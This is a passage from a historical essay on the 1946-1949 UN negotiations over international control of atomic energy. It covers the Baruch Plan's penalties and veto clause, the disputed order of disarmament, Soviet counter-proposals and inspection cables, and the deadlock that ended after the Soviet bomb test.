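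This would have changed which activities the Authority had to treat as dangerous. A government that seized fresh denatured plutonium fuel could have extracted the metal and built a bomb without first removing the denaturant, the slowest step in the consultants' calculation. If it had prepared the bomb design and the workshop beforehand, the two or three years' warning might have shrunk to months. By the consultants' test, the Authority would then have had to take over plutonium-fuelled power reactors and their fuel stores. Nations could have kept the reactors that ran on dilute uranium, provided the Authority took away the used fuel and was confident that nobody had a hidden enrichment plant.

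## Penalties, the veto and the order of disarmament

The consultants had designed a system that would warn governments of a violation and let them decide how to respond. When Baruch presented the American plan at the first meeting of the UNAEC, in New York on 14 June 1946, he told the delegates that a warning was not enough. He wanted the treaty to fix penalties in advance and to prevent any great power from vetoing them. He had much less to say about the order in which states would give up their secrets, plants and bombs, although this order mattered at least as much to the Soviet Union.

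### What Baruch kept and what he changed

In his speech, Baruch kept most of the arrangements the consultants had proposed. The Authority would control dangerous plants, have a monopoly on research into explosives, and spread plants and stockpiles among countries. It would also license and inspect all other atomic work. Baruch was more guarded than the consultants about denaturing, and said the public seemed to have overestimated it as a safety measure.

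The consultants had wanted the Authority to run the mines itself, but Baruch asked only that it bring uranium and thorium under its "dominion", with the form of control depending on the geology and economics of each deposit. Wu traces the change to Baruch's colleagues and to the mining industry. Fred Searls, a mining engineer on the delegation, did not believe that one body could manage all the sources of ore. Mining executives sought Baruch out, and one warned him that an international administration would upset wages and be very hard to manage. John Hancock, also on the delegation, pointed out that some countries produced uranium as a by-product of mines that mattered to their whole economy, and would not hand those mines over. He preferred more inspection to more ownership. Acheson told him that the Russians would never accept inspection as the main safeguard, and the two men took the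 discussion no further.

In a later memorandum, the United States defined "dominion" to mean that the Authority would own all uranium and thorium once it was mined, while nations kept their mines and worked them under the Authority's controls. This weakened the consultants' earliest warning signal, because a national mine would no longer be a violation in itself, and inspectors would have to establish whether all the ore reached the Authority. Baruch limited the damage by keeping the next stage of production, the plants that made bomb material, under the Authority's complete management.

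His main addition was a list of five violations for which the treaty should fix penalties:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- possessing or separating material fit for a bomb illegally;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's activities;
- creating or running a dangerous project without a licence, or against its terms.

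Baruch proposed penalties as serious as the nations wished, and as immediate and certain as possible. He did not say what they would be, but he suggested that the United Nations could punish individuals as well as states, on the principles the Allies were then applying to the German leaders on trial at Nuremberg.

### Baruch's case for punishment

Soon after his appointment, Baruch proposed to Byrnes that the UNAEC negotiate the abolition of all weapons, since no plan for atomic energy alone could guarantee safety. Byrnes called this "a serious mistake", and a senator on the atomic energy committee advised Baruch to keep to his assignment. Wu suggests that Baruch, once confined to atomic energy, tried to make its control as secure as he could.

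Baruch had good reason to distrust a treaty without penalties. He told the UNAEC that states had tried simple renunciation before and it had failed. He gave no examples, but the obvious one was the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, whose signatories renounced war but provided no means of enforcing the promise. Baruch thought the public would not believe in another such treaty, and he wanted "an international law with teeth in it".

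He also argued that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. In private he estimated the warning time at three months to a year, though Wu could not establish where the lower figure came from. If governments spent half that time debating whether to act, the violator would probably be safe. A penalty agreed beforehand would avoid that delay, and a government that expected punishment without debate might never attempt a violation.

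Hancock (1946), *Memorandum of Conversation*, records a talk with Oppenheimer at Baruch's home on 5 April. Oppenheimer had great faith that the American people would act quickly if some nation broke away from the agreement, but Hancock did not share it. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, and he doubted that official confirmation would have made the United States fight. He also thought that an atomic attack on a country merely for breaking the rules would put a heavy strain on "the moral fibre of America", and he called this the crux of the issue.

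Hancock's doubt both supports and weakens the case for Baruch's proposal. If people tend to find excuses for inaction when the time comes to act, it makes sense to bind them beforehand. But if an unmistakable warning would not make a nation fight, a treaty clause might not either.

Baruch turned to the veto because the United Nations Charter let any permanent member use it to block its own punishment. By June 1946 the Soviet Union had used its veto often enough that Americans expected it to do this. Baruch insisted that he wanted to change the rule only for atomic energy, and that there must be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

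### The reply that punishment means war

Acheson's committee and the consultants met Baruch's delegation before the speech and unanimously opposed the penalties. Historians differ over why the consultants had left enforcement out. The Department of Energy's history says they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to Wu, they left it out because Conant had told them at the outset that sanctions were a matter for the Security Council, and one of them thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to comment on the subject. They had clearly thought about enforcement, because they expected a violation to end in war.

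While the group was drafting the report, one member imagined how a seizure would lead to war. The ruler of an invented country, Ruritania, decides to remove the denaturant from the fuel in a plant and sends soldiers to expel the Authority's international staff. He will need about a year to make a bomb. When the other member states get no satisfactory answer about their missing inspectors, they go to war with him. They use conventional weapons, since nobody has atomic bombs, and their aircraft attack the plant first.

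Punishment would work against a small country, but Baruch was mostly concerned with the Soviet Union. Acheson argued that punishing a great power could only mean war, and that promising to do so in a treaty would only give Moscow a reason to reject it. Baruch objected that the report offered only a warning device. Lilienthal agreed, but he and Acheson replied that nobody could have absolute security.

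Walter Lippmann, an influential American newspaper columnist, also argued in 1946 that punishing a state means making war on its whole population, which peaceful nations will put off as long as they can, whatever the voting rules. He preferred world laws that bound individuals, so that officials who broke them would answer for it personally. Baruch's remark about Nuremberg also implied that individuals should be held responsible. But the Allies could try German leaders only because they had conquered Germany, and nobody could expect to arrest a minister in Moscow or Washington without a war.

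Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce and a former vice-president, addressed the subject in a long letter to Truman on 23 July. Wallace (1946), in *Achieving an Atmosphere of Mutual Trust and Confidence*, asked for a treaty with "a definite sequence of events" leading to international control. He also dismissed the quarrel over the veto, arguing that a state that broke the treaty would have nothing to veto, because the other signatories could take whatever action they thought necessary, including declaring war.

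Officials also had doubts. When Baruch consulted the military chiefs, General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz questioned whether sanctions would be effective or acceptable, while General Carl Spaatz of the air forces supported sanctions. About two weeks after the speech, an internal State Department memorandum (1946) advised limiting the talks to the Authority's functions and called it "unwise even to branch out to the enforcement problem now".

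### What removing the veto would have changed

The value of the clause depends on who breaks the treaty. The Security Council could already punish a small state without a powerful ally, because none of the five permanent members would have a reason to object, so removing the veto would have changed nothing in that case.

The clause removing the veto would have mattered more if the small state had a great power as its protector. If a Soviet ally had expelled the Authority's staff, Moscow could have vetoed sanctions under the ordinary rules. Under Baruch's rules it could not, and other states could lawfully have cut off trade or bombed the plant, though they would still have had to judge whether Moscow would fight for its ally.

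A Council vote could authorise a war against a great power but could not make it easier to win. The United States was demobilising quickly and had few bombs, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies in the middle of Europe. Any government deciding whether to attack would have given these facts much more weight than the Council's voting rules. Acheson, Lippmann and Wallace were right on this point.

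Wallace passed over a legal difficulty. Article 51 of the Charter allows states to defend themselves without the Council's permission "if an armed attack occurs", but a government enriching uranium in a seized plant has not yet attacked anyone. The American delegation saw this and suggested in a later memorandum that the treaty could define "armed attack" to include some of the steps leading up to one. This would have given the other signatories a legal basis for early action without changing the Council's voting rules. It might also have been dangerous, because each government would have judged for itself when a neighbour's preparations amounted to an attack.

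The same memorandum separated grave offences from minor ones. The Authority would make administrative decisions on its own, and the Council could enforce the Authority's less serious rulings as procedural matters, to which the veto did not apply. Only the five grave violations needed the new exception to the veto, but they were defined very widely. "Wilful interference" might mean a tank at the gate of a reactor or a long quarrel over which road an inspector could use. Baruch left the penalty for each to later negotiation.

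Without the veto, any seven of the Council's eleven members could have found the Soviet Union guilty and authorised war against it, and most of the eleven leaned towards Washington. A news report reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* quotes Gromyko's objection that the American proposals undermined the basis on which the Council worked and contradicted the Charter. The United States answered that states would enter the treaty freely and that the exception to the veto was narrow. This answer was legally sound, but it gave Moscow no reason to want such a treaty.

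The United States had once taken much the same view of its own position. During the drafting of the Charter, American experts looked for a way to let the Council override at least one permanent member. According to a history by Ruth Russell that Wu quotes, they gave up because the administration would not let anyone order American forces into a future war without American consent. Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to accept a risk that Washington had refused in 1945, and at a time when the United States was much less likely to lose a vote.

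The argument also became confused with a separate one about how the Authority would make everyday decisions. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control body should decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bernhard Bechhoefer, whose history of the negotiations Wu uses, thought that Western delegates should have asked which cases Moscow had in mind. They could then have discussed the powers of the Authority, a much less sensitive subject than the veto. Wu blames the missed chance on Baruch's stubbornness, but Baruch had resigned in January 1947, so his successors share the responsibility. Bechhoefer's broader criticism is that the clause let the Soviet Union oppose the plan by defending the Charter, without having to explain what was wrong with the system of control.

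### What each side would give up, and when

The consultants had not wanted to write about stages, and their first draft said little more than that a survey of raw materials had to come first. Bush, Conant and Groves insisted that it say more. Bush pointed out that the United States was disbanding its army and now depended on the bomb, so if control came in a single step, the Soviet Union would have the stronger forces. Groves wanted the stages set out explicitly, to show where Americans would stand "if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". Acheson saw the early stages as a test of other nations' good faith, after which the United States could go on or stop.

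The consultants were unhappy about writing the last section of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. They thought it bad tactics to put distrust of other nations into an American proposal, but concluded that somebody else would write the section if they refused. It separates the steps that the plan itself required from those that governments could arrange as they liked. Only one large step had a fixed place in the order. The Authority had to locate and control the world's uranium and thorium before it could do anything else of importance. It could set up laboratories, planning boards and a temporary system of accounts for the American plants at about the same time.

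The consultants put everything that made the United States an atomic power in the other group: its ore, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, its bombs, its stock of bomb material and the laboratory at Los Alamos. They left the timing of each to negotiation, but said that the end of the American monopoly could not be "indefinitely postponed". In his letter forwarding the report, Acheson added that the plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs either when it proposed the plan or when the Authority began work. It would have to stop "at some stage", and the American government would decide when.

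Baruch was slightly more definite, saying that bomb production would stop and existing bombs would be disposed of once the world had agreed on an adequate system of control, put it into effective operation and set up punishments. He said the charter should specify the stages or how to move between them, but he gave no dates. Truman was blunter in his private instructions. He wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

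Gromyko's draft treaty, presented on 19 June, reversed the Baruch Plan's order by proposing a ban before the negotiation of control. *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* (1946) relayed the Soviet press account, which described an agreement to ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy existing stores.

| Step | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet draft |
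|---|---|---|---|
| During negotiations | The United States discloses some theoretical information | The United States discloses what others need to understand its proposals | States discuss exchanging scientific information |
| Treaty takes effect | The United States gives the Authority the practical information that each new task requires | Same | All states renounce the use and production of bombs |
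| First operations | All states reveal their ore and admit surveyors; American plants keep running | All states reveal their ore and accept the Authority's "dominion" over it | States pass laws within six months to punish violators |
| Later operations | The United States transfers plants and bomb material on a negotiated schedule | The United States yields control as each stage requires | States negotiate a system of control |
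| Bomb production stops | At an unspecified stage | When control works and penalties exist; no date | When the treaty takes effect |
| Existing bombs go | On a negotiated schedule | After control works, on terms set by the treaty | Within three months |

Each side described its own order as the safe one. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would open its territory while the United States was still making bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would give up its bombs before anybody could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In a speech that October, Baruch asked why America alone should disarm "in the cause of good will".

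The Soviet draft would have required the United States to give up somewhat less than this suggests. It banned bombs but did not ban national plants for enriching uranium and making plutonium. The United States could have dismantled every bomb, kept the cores, and continued producing plutonium at Hanford. This gap was also the draft's main defect, since the Soviet Union could legally have built the same plants. When the two sides later argued over the word "destruction", the American delegate said that the real issue was control of the nuclear fuel inside the bombs. Soviet delegates agreed that the fuel should not be destroyed, but refused to discuss control of it separately from destruction of the weapons.

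By the end of 1946 the majority on the UNAEC proposed that the Commission itself should decide when each stage was complete. To Moscow, this meant that a body in which it was regularly outvoted would judge whether Soviet territory was open enough for the United States to begin disarming.

### The size of the American stockpile

The United States kept the number of its bombs secret, so most delegates were arguing over a number they did not know. The Federation of American Scientists, which maintains the most widely used public estimate, gives these figures.

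| Year | American bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

Older tables from the Natural Resources Defense Council list more bombs, 11 for 1946 and 235 for 1949, but show the same pattern. The United States had very few bombs when Baruch spoke, and stored them as components that crews would have had to assemble before use. The stockpile then grew nearly twentyfold during three years of talks.

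Destroying nine bombs would have been a small sacrifice for the United States, which could replace them. Halting production would have been a more meaningful concession, because the plants were worth far more than the stockpile. It would also have been a small concession at first. By the federation's figures, the United States added only four bombs between 1946 and 1947, but 120 between 1948 and 1949. As Washington put off the date for a halt, the concession it would have to make grew larger.

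The small number of bombs also weakened the threat behind Baruch's penalties. Nine bombs could have done terrible damage to Soviet cities, but American planners could not count on them to stop an army already in Germany. Wallace thought an attack on Russia would prompt the Red Army to occupy all of continental Europe immediately, and asked whether the United States would then be prepared to destroy Europe's cities as well.

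### Wallace and the two cards

Wallace's letter contained the most pointed criticism of the American stages. He thought the Soviet Union had only two cards in the negotiation, because the United States did not know how far Soviet atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union possessed. The United States held bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and air bases around the world. Yet the American plan asked Moscow to show both of its cards at the start, after which Washington would decide whether to continue.

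Wallace asked Truman to consider how it would look "if Russia had the atomic bomb and we did not". He also pointed out that the United States was still making bombs while it negotiated. In July it exploded two of them in tests at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. He thought that such actions made American diplomacy look like "lip service to peace". He wanted the treaty to commit the United States to disclose information and destroy its bombs at specified times, or in return for specified actions by others.

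He did not claim this would succeed. He conceded that Moscow might prefer to stall until it had caught up, according to Papers Past's *Wallace Again*, a news agency report from September 1946, but he thought the United States should seek an agreement anyway. The Commerce Department published the letter that month because it was about to leak.

Publication started a public row between Baruch and Wallace. The editors' notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt* record that they met but failed to agree about what the plan said. On 2 October Baruch told reporters that Wallace's account was either misinformation or "complete distortion". Wallace answered that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" attitude had caused the impasse.

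The text of the plan partly supports Baruch. He had proposed that an agreed charter should govern the stages, so the United States would not have been free to stop at will. But he also made every American concession depend on "an adequate system of control becoming fully effective", without saying how anyone would measure adequacy. Wallace was right that Moscow could not tell from the proposal when, or after what event, the United States would give up its last bomb. He was also right that the Soviet Union would have to reveal more at the beginning, because both American documents put the survey of raw materials first.

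### The risk of moving first

A simple example shows why the order matters so much. Suppose that a state values completed international control at 4, compared with 0 for having no agreement. If it disarms or opens up first and the other side does not follow, it loses 6. Let p be the chance that the other side reciprocates. Moving first is worthwhile only if

4p − 6(1 − p) > 0

which means that p must be above 0.6. A state that wants control, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that its rival does too, will still refuse to go first.

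Now suppose that the two sides divide the process into small steps, so that a state which finds itself cheated can stop after losing only 1. The condition becomes

4p − (1 − p) > 0

and p need only be above 0.2. The state has not become more trusting, but it can now afford to find out whether its rival is honest. This was the logic of Bush's three stages in 1945, and of the UNAEC's instruction to proceed by stages that would build confidence.

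The 20 per cent refers to the chance that the whole process succeeds, because the benefit of 4 arrives only at the end. If there are six steps, and the other side reciprocates at each with probability q, the chance of completing all six is q⁶. The expected value of starting is 5q⁶ − 1, which is positive when q is above about 0.76. A state therefore needs a fair amount of confidence in each step to start, but less as the process goes on. With one step left, it will continue if it puts the chance of reciprocation above 20 per cent.

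The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that small steps help only if each side would lose little by being cheated at any one of them. The American stages met this condition only for the United States, which would keep its existing plants during the transition and at first risk only some theoretical information. The consultants thought that disclosing this information might shorten a rival's programme by a year or so, or perhaps not at all.

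The United States could also release its knowledge in stages. A committee of Manhattan Project scientists had sorted the secret information into three classes: material to publish at once, to publish eventually, and to withhold until effective control existed. The consultants calculated that the first UN discussions needed some of the first class and about a third of the second. Weapon design could stay secret until the Authority began its own research on explosives, perhaps years later.

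The Soviet Union could not divide its secrets like this, and would have had to reveal nearly everything to get anything in return. The Authority needed a complete account of the world's ore, because a country that revealed half of its mines might be supplying a bomb programme from the other half. The consultants expected that the Authority might have to certify its control of raw materials before taking up other functions.

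The Soviet Union also could not have taken back the information from the survey. A government that stops making bombs can start again, and one that has sealed its bomb material can break the seal. But nobody can move a uranium mine, and moving an enrichment plant means building another one. If the agreement had collapsed after the survey, the United States would still have known where the Soviet mines and plants were, and it had the bombers to attack them. Even if the Authority had locked up its maps, the international staff would have carried this knowledge home. In the terms of the example, the Soviet Union's first step might have exposed it to a loss closer to 6 than to 1, while the United States' first step exposed it to a loss of about 1. At that step, the Soviet Union would have needed to be three times as confident as the United States.

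In a fairer exchange, the United States would have offered something valuable in return for the survey. In November 1945, Bush and Groves had suggested storing new bomb material as bars under international inspection. The United States could have done this while surveyors worked in the Soviet Union, and resumed making bombs if Moscow turned them away. In 1946 it would have risked only a handful of bombs. But the Soviet Union would still have had to admit the surveyors, and sealing the material in a Tennessee store would not have made their map of Soviet mines any less useful for American bombing.

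## The Soviet response and the negotiations to 1949

Gromyko answered Baruch on 19 June 1946 with a three-page draft treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946). Under its terms, every state would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and storing them, and to destroy all stocks, including unfinished bombs, within three months. A breach would count as a serious crime against humanity, and each government would have six months to pass laws punishing it severely. The treaty would take effect once the Security Council had approved it and half the signatories, including all five permanent members, had ratified it.

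Gromyko's draft did not mention inspectors. In a second paper, on organising the UNAEC's work, he proposed a committee to study control and sanctions, but he wanted the ban in force before governments decided how to check compliance.

Because the penalties would rest on national law, a government that built a bomb in secret would have to prosecute its own officials for obeying orders. On 31 July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *ATOMIC ENERGY CONTROL*, Gromyko told a UNAEC committee that the Security Council could also impose sanctions, and that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. But with the veto intact, neither kind of penalty could be enforced against the Soviet Union or the United States, the two countries most likely to build bombs.

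Gromyko's main argument for starting with a ban, as he told the UN Security Council's *106th meeting* (1947), was that a full system of control would take a long time to work out and governments should not leave the bomb legal in the meantime. He also pointed out that they had already banned poison gas and germ warfare. This precedent was weaker than he suggested, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but allowed states to make and store it. Several entered the Second World War with large stocks, and fear of retaliation probably did more than the treaty to keep gas off the battlefields of Europe. Gromyko was asking the United States to destroy its bombs, and with them its means of retaliation.

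### What Moscow stood to gain

Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister, chaired the UN Atomic Energy Commission's first round of informal talks in July 1946. His summary, which the commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946) reprints, records that every member agreed in principle to ban atomic weapons at some stage. Only the Soviet delegate wanted the ban immediately. Evatt observed that a bare promise to disarm would at that point apply only to the United States.

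By then Stalin's bomb programme was well under way. A small project had begun in September 1942, and on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, he put a Special Committee under his security chief, Lavrentii Beria, in charge of a crash effort. The Soviet delegation in New York evidently took instructions from this committee as well as from the foreign ministry, so the officials building the Soviet bomb helped decide their government's position on banning atomic weapons.

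Russian archives have since released some of Stalin's correspondence on the talks. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, discusses it in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020) and concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the negotiations closely, though this does not mean they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin wanted his own bomb and wanted to deny the United States any political benefit from its monopoly. It therefore made sense to criticise Baruch's plan while offering a coherent alternative.

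Gromyko's draft served both aims whether or not Washington accepted it. If the Americans signed, they would lose their bombs within three months, while the Soviet Union could lawfully go on building plants for bomb material. If they refused, Moscow could tell the world that the United States had refused to outlaw the bomb. The draft's one weakness as propaganda was that it made the Soviet Union look afraid of inspectors.

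Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko was speaking in old age and with hindsight, and his son published the recollection in 2009. But his account fits the dates, since Stalin had ordered the crash programme ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Nothing in the later record suggests that Stalin slowed it during the negotiations. Historians still disagree about whether a different American offer might have changed his mind.

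### The July rejection and the scientists' finding

On 24 July Gromyko gave a committee of the UNAEC his considered reply to the Americans. He argued that the Security Council already had full power over atomic energy, because it was a question of peace and security. Under the American scheme, the Authority would decide which disputes to send to the Council, and would in practice be independent of it. The Americans also wanted the treaty to declare atomic energy an international matter, so that the Charter's protection of domestic affairs would not apply. Gromyko objected that national sovereignty was the foundation of the United Nations, and that a breach of it might threaten the organisation's existence.

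He ended by saying that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "in their present form", either as a whole or in their separate parts. Accounts that omit "in their present form" make the rejection sound more final than it was. Still, he had objected to an independent Authority, the loss of the veto and the limits on sovereignty, and little of Baruch's plan would have remained without them.

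Evatt had already found the flaw in relying on the Council. Under the Charter, it could use its enforcement powers only against a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It could not license reactors or make the many small decisions that control would require. Within a year the Soviet Union itself proposed a separate control body.

The politicians were deadlocked, so on 31 July the committee asked a panel of scientists, one from each of the twelve member countries, whether effective control was possible. The scientists met almost daily through August. In a report they adopted unanimously on 26 September, they said they had found nothing in the available facts to suggest that control was "not technologically feasible". They were hopeful about safeguards at the mines and most worried about the plants that made concentrated nuclear fuel, because a government could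 use the product in bombs immediately.

The finding was cautious, since the panel deliberately left out politics and recommended no particular system. The Soviet member voted for the report but noted that it rested on "limited and incomplete" information, which made most of its conclusions hypothetical. His reservation was fair, because the United States was still keeping the details of its plants secret. Still, the report made it hard for any government to argue that control was physically impossible.

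It also got the talks moving. On 8 October the committee unanimously accepted a Canadian proposal to consider what safeguards were needed at each step in the production of atomic energy, from the mine to the reactor. Delegates and experts met informally about twice a week from 15 October. By 13 December they had a draft on how to detect diversion and secret plants, but had only begun to consider what to do if a government seized a plant.

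### Inspection in Stalin's cables

Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and Beria on 12 October to urge a more active approach than the Soviet side's "passive defense" in the debate. According to Holloway's essay for the Wilson Center, Skobeltsyn considered the Soviet position weak because it seemed to reject the whole idea of verification.

Stalin changed the public position two weeks later. In written answers to Baillie (1946), the president of the United Press news agency, he said that Russia had no atomic bomb and that strict international control was necessary. The next day, 29 October, however, Molotov condemned Baruch's plan in the General Assembly as a device to preserve the American monopoly. He warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with bombs of its own, "and perhaps something else". He introduced a four-point resolution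 calling for general disarmament, with a ban on the military use of atomic energy as the first task. The text he had sent Stalin for approval two days earlier did not mention inspection.

Molotov (1946), in *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* complained on 7 November that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan for leaving out control. (Stalin was in Sochi and used "Druzhkov" as a cover name.) Molotov suggested adding a fifth point that would set up permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, under the Security Council. He said that if the Assembly adopted it, Moscow would have to work out more specific proposals, so he was proposing inspection before his government had decided what it would involve.

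Stalin agreed two days later. Stalin (1946), in *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov*, wrote that control of an atomic ban "can and should be constant". He wanted inspectors of ordinary armaments to leave once states had made their reductions, because keeping the inspectors longer was "not to our advantage". He also suggested that the Soviet delegation attach the American inspection scheme to its main proposal, instead of introducing its own, and present the result as a joint Russian-American plan. He told Molotov to stress in speeches that the Soviet Union had never misused the veto.

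The cables show that Stalin was willing to endorse permanent atomic inspection on paper, but they are much weaker evidence that he would have let inspectors into Soviet plants. He and Molotov discussed wording, tactics and bad publicity, and neither mentioned what the inspectors would see or what would happen to Beria's programme. Their silence proves little, since they had other channels for so secret a subject. But both men put inspection under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and scheduled it to follow a ban that would already have disarmed the United States, so they risked very little by promising it.

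It did help to produce an agreed text. The Americans submitted their own draft on disarmament, and in early December Stalin accepted it as a basis, with changes. On 14 December the General Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution that called the elimination of atomic weapons an urgent objective and asked the Security Council to hasten work on "a draft convention or conventions" for control and inspection, which were to include the ban. Gromyko later cited the word "urgent" to support an immediate ban. The Americans could reply that the Assembly had made the ban part of the agreements on control. Their reading fits the wording better, but the plural "conventions" allowed for a separate treaty, and the resolution did not settle whether the ban or the controls had to come first.

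### The vote of 30 December 1946

In November the UNAEC decided to report to the Security Council by 31 December, when several members would give up their seats. On 5 December, before the order was settled, Baruch proposed that the report endorse the main principles of his plan. Gromyko cabled the text to Moscow, including the clause against the veto. On 17 December Gromyko withdrew from the discussion, saying he needed more time to study the proposals, and three days later the Commission accepted their principles without him.

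Some delegations tried to soften the veto clause by rewording it to have the same effect without using the word "veto". The committee that drafted the report could not agree on the phrase "by veto or otherwise" and left the decision to the full Commission. Poland's delegate thought any report would be premature until the five permanent members had agreed on the principles.

Gromyko returned on 30 December and spoke in English, which he rarely did. According to the newspaper report that the Columbia Journalism School reproduces, he said the control body should be able to decide by majority vote in appropriate cases, a concession Molotov had already made in the Assembly. He also offered to go through the American proposals item by item. Baruch moved that the Commission adopt the report as it stood, which it did that afternoon by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

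Gromyko may have been stalling, as he had avoided the debate for almost two weeks. But if the Americans had accepted his offer, they would have given up only their deadline, and they would have found out whether he was prepared to bargain.

This vote took place in the UNAEC, which sent its report to the Security Council the next day, although some later accounts place the vote in the Council itself. The Council had only eleven members, too few for ten votes in favour and two abstentions, and one of the votes in favour came from Canada, which had no seat on the Council. The difference matters because the UNAEC decided everything by simple majority. The Soviet Union had no veto there, so it could not have stopped the report by voting against it.

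The Soviet Union could have vetoed the plan in the Security Council, but the Council did not vote on whether to adopt it in 1947. After a month of debate, it passed a resolution on 10 March that treated all agreement so far as preliminary and asked the UNAEC for a second report. In the debate on 5 March, Gromyko explained why majority rule in the Authority alarmed his government. He said that the majority might take one-sided decisions and that the Soviet people could not count on its goodwill, so the Soviet Union would not place its economy under the majority's control.

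This was a reasonable fear for a state that had just lost a vote ten to none, since the Authority's choice of sites would also decide who got its power. Soviet writers went further and overstated the case by claiming that the United States itself would be in charge, when the American plants would also have come under the Authority. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021) repeats the claim.

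### The Soviet inspection plan of June 1947

On 11 June 1947 Gromyko at last presented a detailed Soviet plan for control. An international commission, made up of the states on the UNAEC, would have its own inspectors. They would inspect mines and plants in every country, check their accounts, and weigh and analyse their material. Inspections would normally be periodic, but the commission could order a special investigation if it suspected a violation. Nations would keep their mines and plants. The commission could make recommendations to governments and report violators to the Security Council, which would decide on any punishment, subject to the veto.

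This was a substantial offer for a government as secretive as Stalin's, and it went well beyond the draft of June 1946. But the Soviet delegates still insisted that the ban come into force first.

The Western delegations rejected the Soviet plan for much the same reasons that had led the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants to abandon inspection of national plants. The inspectors would mostly visit declared sites, so it was also hard to see what would prompt a special investigation. These were serious defects, but more frequent visits and wider rights of access could have reduced them. The majority did not try to amend the plan this way, because it regarded ownership by the Authority as essential.

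In a UN General Assembly debate in November 1949, the Chinese delegate complained that the Soviet Union had taken more than a year to submit any proposals on inspection. The Soviet delegate replied that the draft of June 1946 had already provided for severe penalties. This did not answer the complaint, because violations must be detected before they can be punished.

The majority meanwhile added national quotas to its scheme. Its second report, which the UNAEC adopted in September 1947 against the Soviet vote, proposed that the treaty fix each country's share of the plants and nuclear fuel. Fixed quotas would have limited the Authority's freedom to favour one country over another, which partly met Gromyko's complaint about the majority, but they did not change the Soviet position. A draft directive of November 1948, which the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International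 Control of Atomic Energy* summarises, told the Soviet delegation that quotas would be useless unless states first prohibited atomic weapons.

### Deadlock and the Soviet test

By the spring of 1948 most members of the UNAEC saw no purpose in continuing. In its third report, on 17 May, the Commission recommended by nine votes to two that it suspend its work. The United States then asked the Security Council to approve all three reports. Dmitry Manuilsky, who represented Soviet Ukraine, which had its own seat at the United Nations, told the Council on 22 June that suspension would wreck the Assembly's resolutions on atomic weapons. The Council voted nine to two in favour of the motion, but the Soviet Union, as a permanent member, vetoed it. In the same month, Soviet engineers in the Urals started up the reactor that would make the plutonium for their first bomb.

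That autumn, at the General Assembly in Paris, the Soviet Union made another proposal, for two treaties, one for the ban and one for control, which states would sign and bring into force at the same time. This dropped Gromyko's original demand that the ban come first. The main American objection still applied, because even if both treaties took effect on the same day, an inspectorate would need months or years to hire staff, check records and visit mines. On 4 November the Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by forty votes to six and told the UNAEC to keep trying.

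| Issue | Soviet position, June 1946 | Soviet position, end of 1948 | Position of the United States and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on atomic weapons | Before control | In force at the same time as the control treaty | Part of a single treaty, carried out in stages |
| Inspection | Left for later study | Periodic visits, and special investigations on suspicion | Constant supervision by the Authority |
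| Votes in the control body | Not specified | By majority | By majority |
| Dangerous plants | National | National | The Authority's |
| Punishment of a permanent member | Subject to the veto | Subject to the veto | No veto |

The Soviet Union made most of the concessions, but it had also started further from any workable system. The United States still had not said when it would disarm. Neither side changed its mind about who should own the plants or whether the veto should protect a violator. Delegates could not compromise on these questions as easily as on the number of inspectors or the frequency of visits.

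On 29 July 1949 the UNAEC resolved that it could do nothing more until its six permanent members (the five great powers and Canada) had found some basis for agreement. The six began private consultations in August. On 29 August the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in Kazakhstan. American aircraft picked up the radioactive debris, and Truman announced the explosion on 23 September.

The test removed the inequality that Gromyko had complained of since 1946, but it also created a new problem for any system of control. The Soviet Union had now been producing plutonium for a year, and the United States for almost five. Inspectors would have had to work out how much each country had already made, relying largely on its own records, before they could be confident that it had hidden none. Every further month of production would make this calculation harder.

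The six governments kept meeting, but their positions changed little. On 25 October the other five issued a statement that blamed the failure on the Soviet Union's refusal to accept limits on its sovereignty. Moscow continued to blame the American wish for an atomic monopoly, although that monopoly had ended. In January 1950 the Soviet delegate walked out of the consultations because Nationalist China still held the Chinese seat after the Communist victory, and the six did not meet again. The General Assembly dissolved the UNAEC on 11 January 1952 and gave its work to a new Disarmament Commission, which would deal with both atomic and conventional weapons.

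## How American politics shaped the offer

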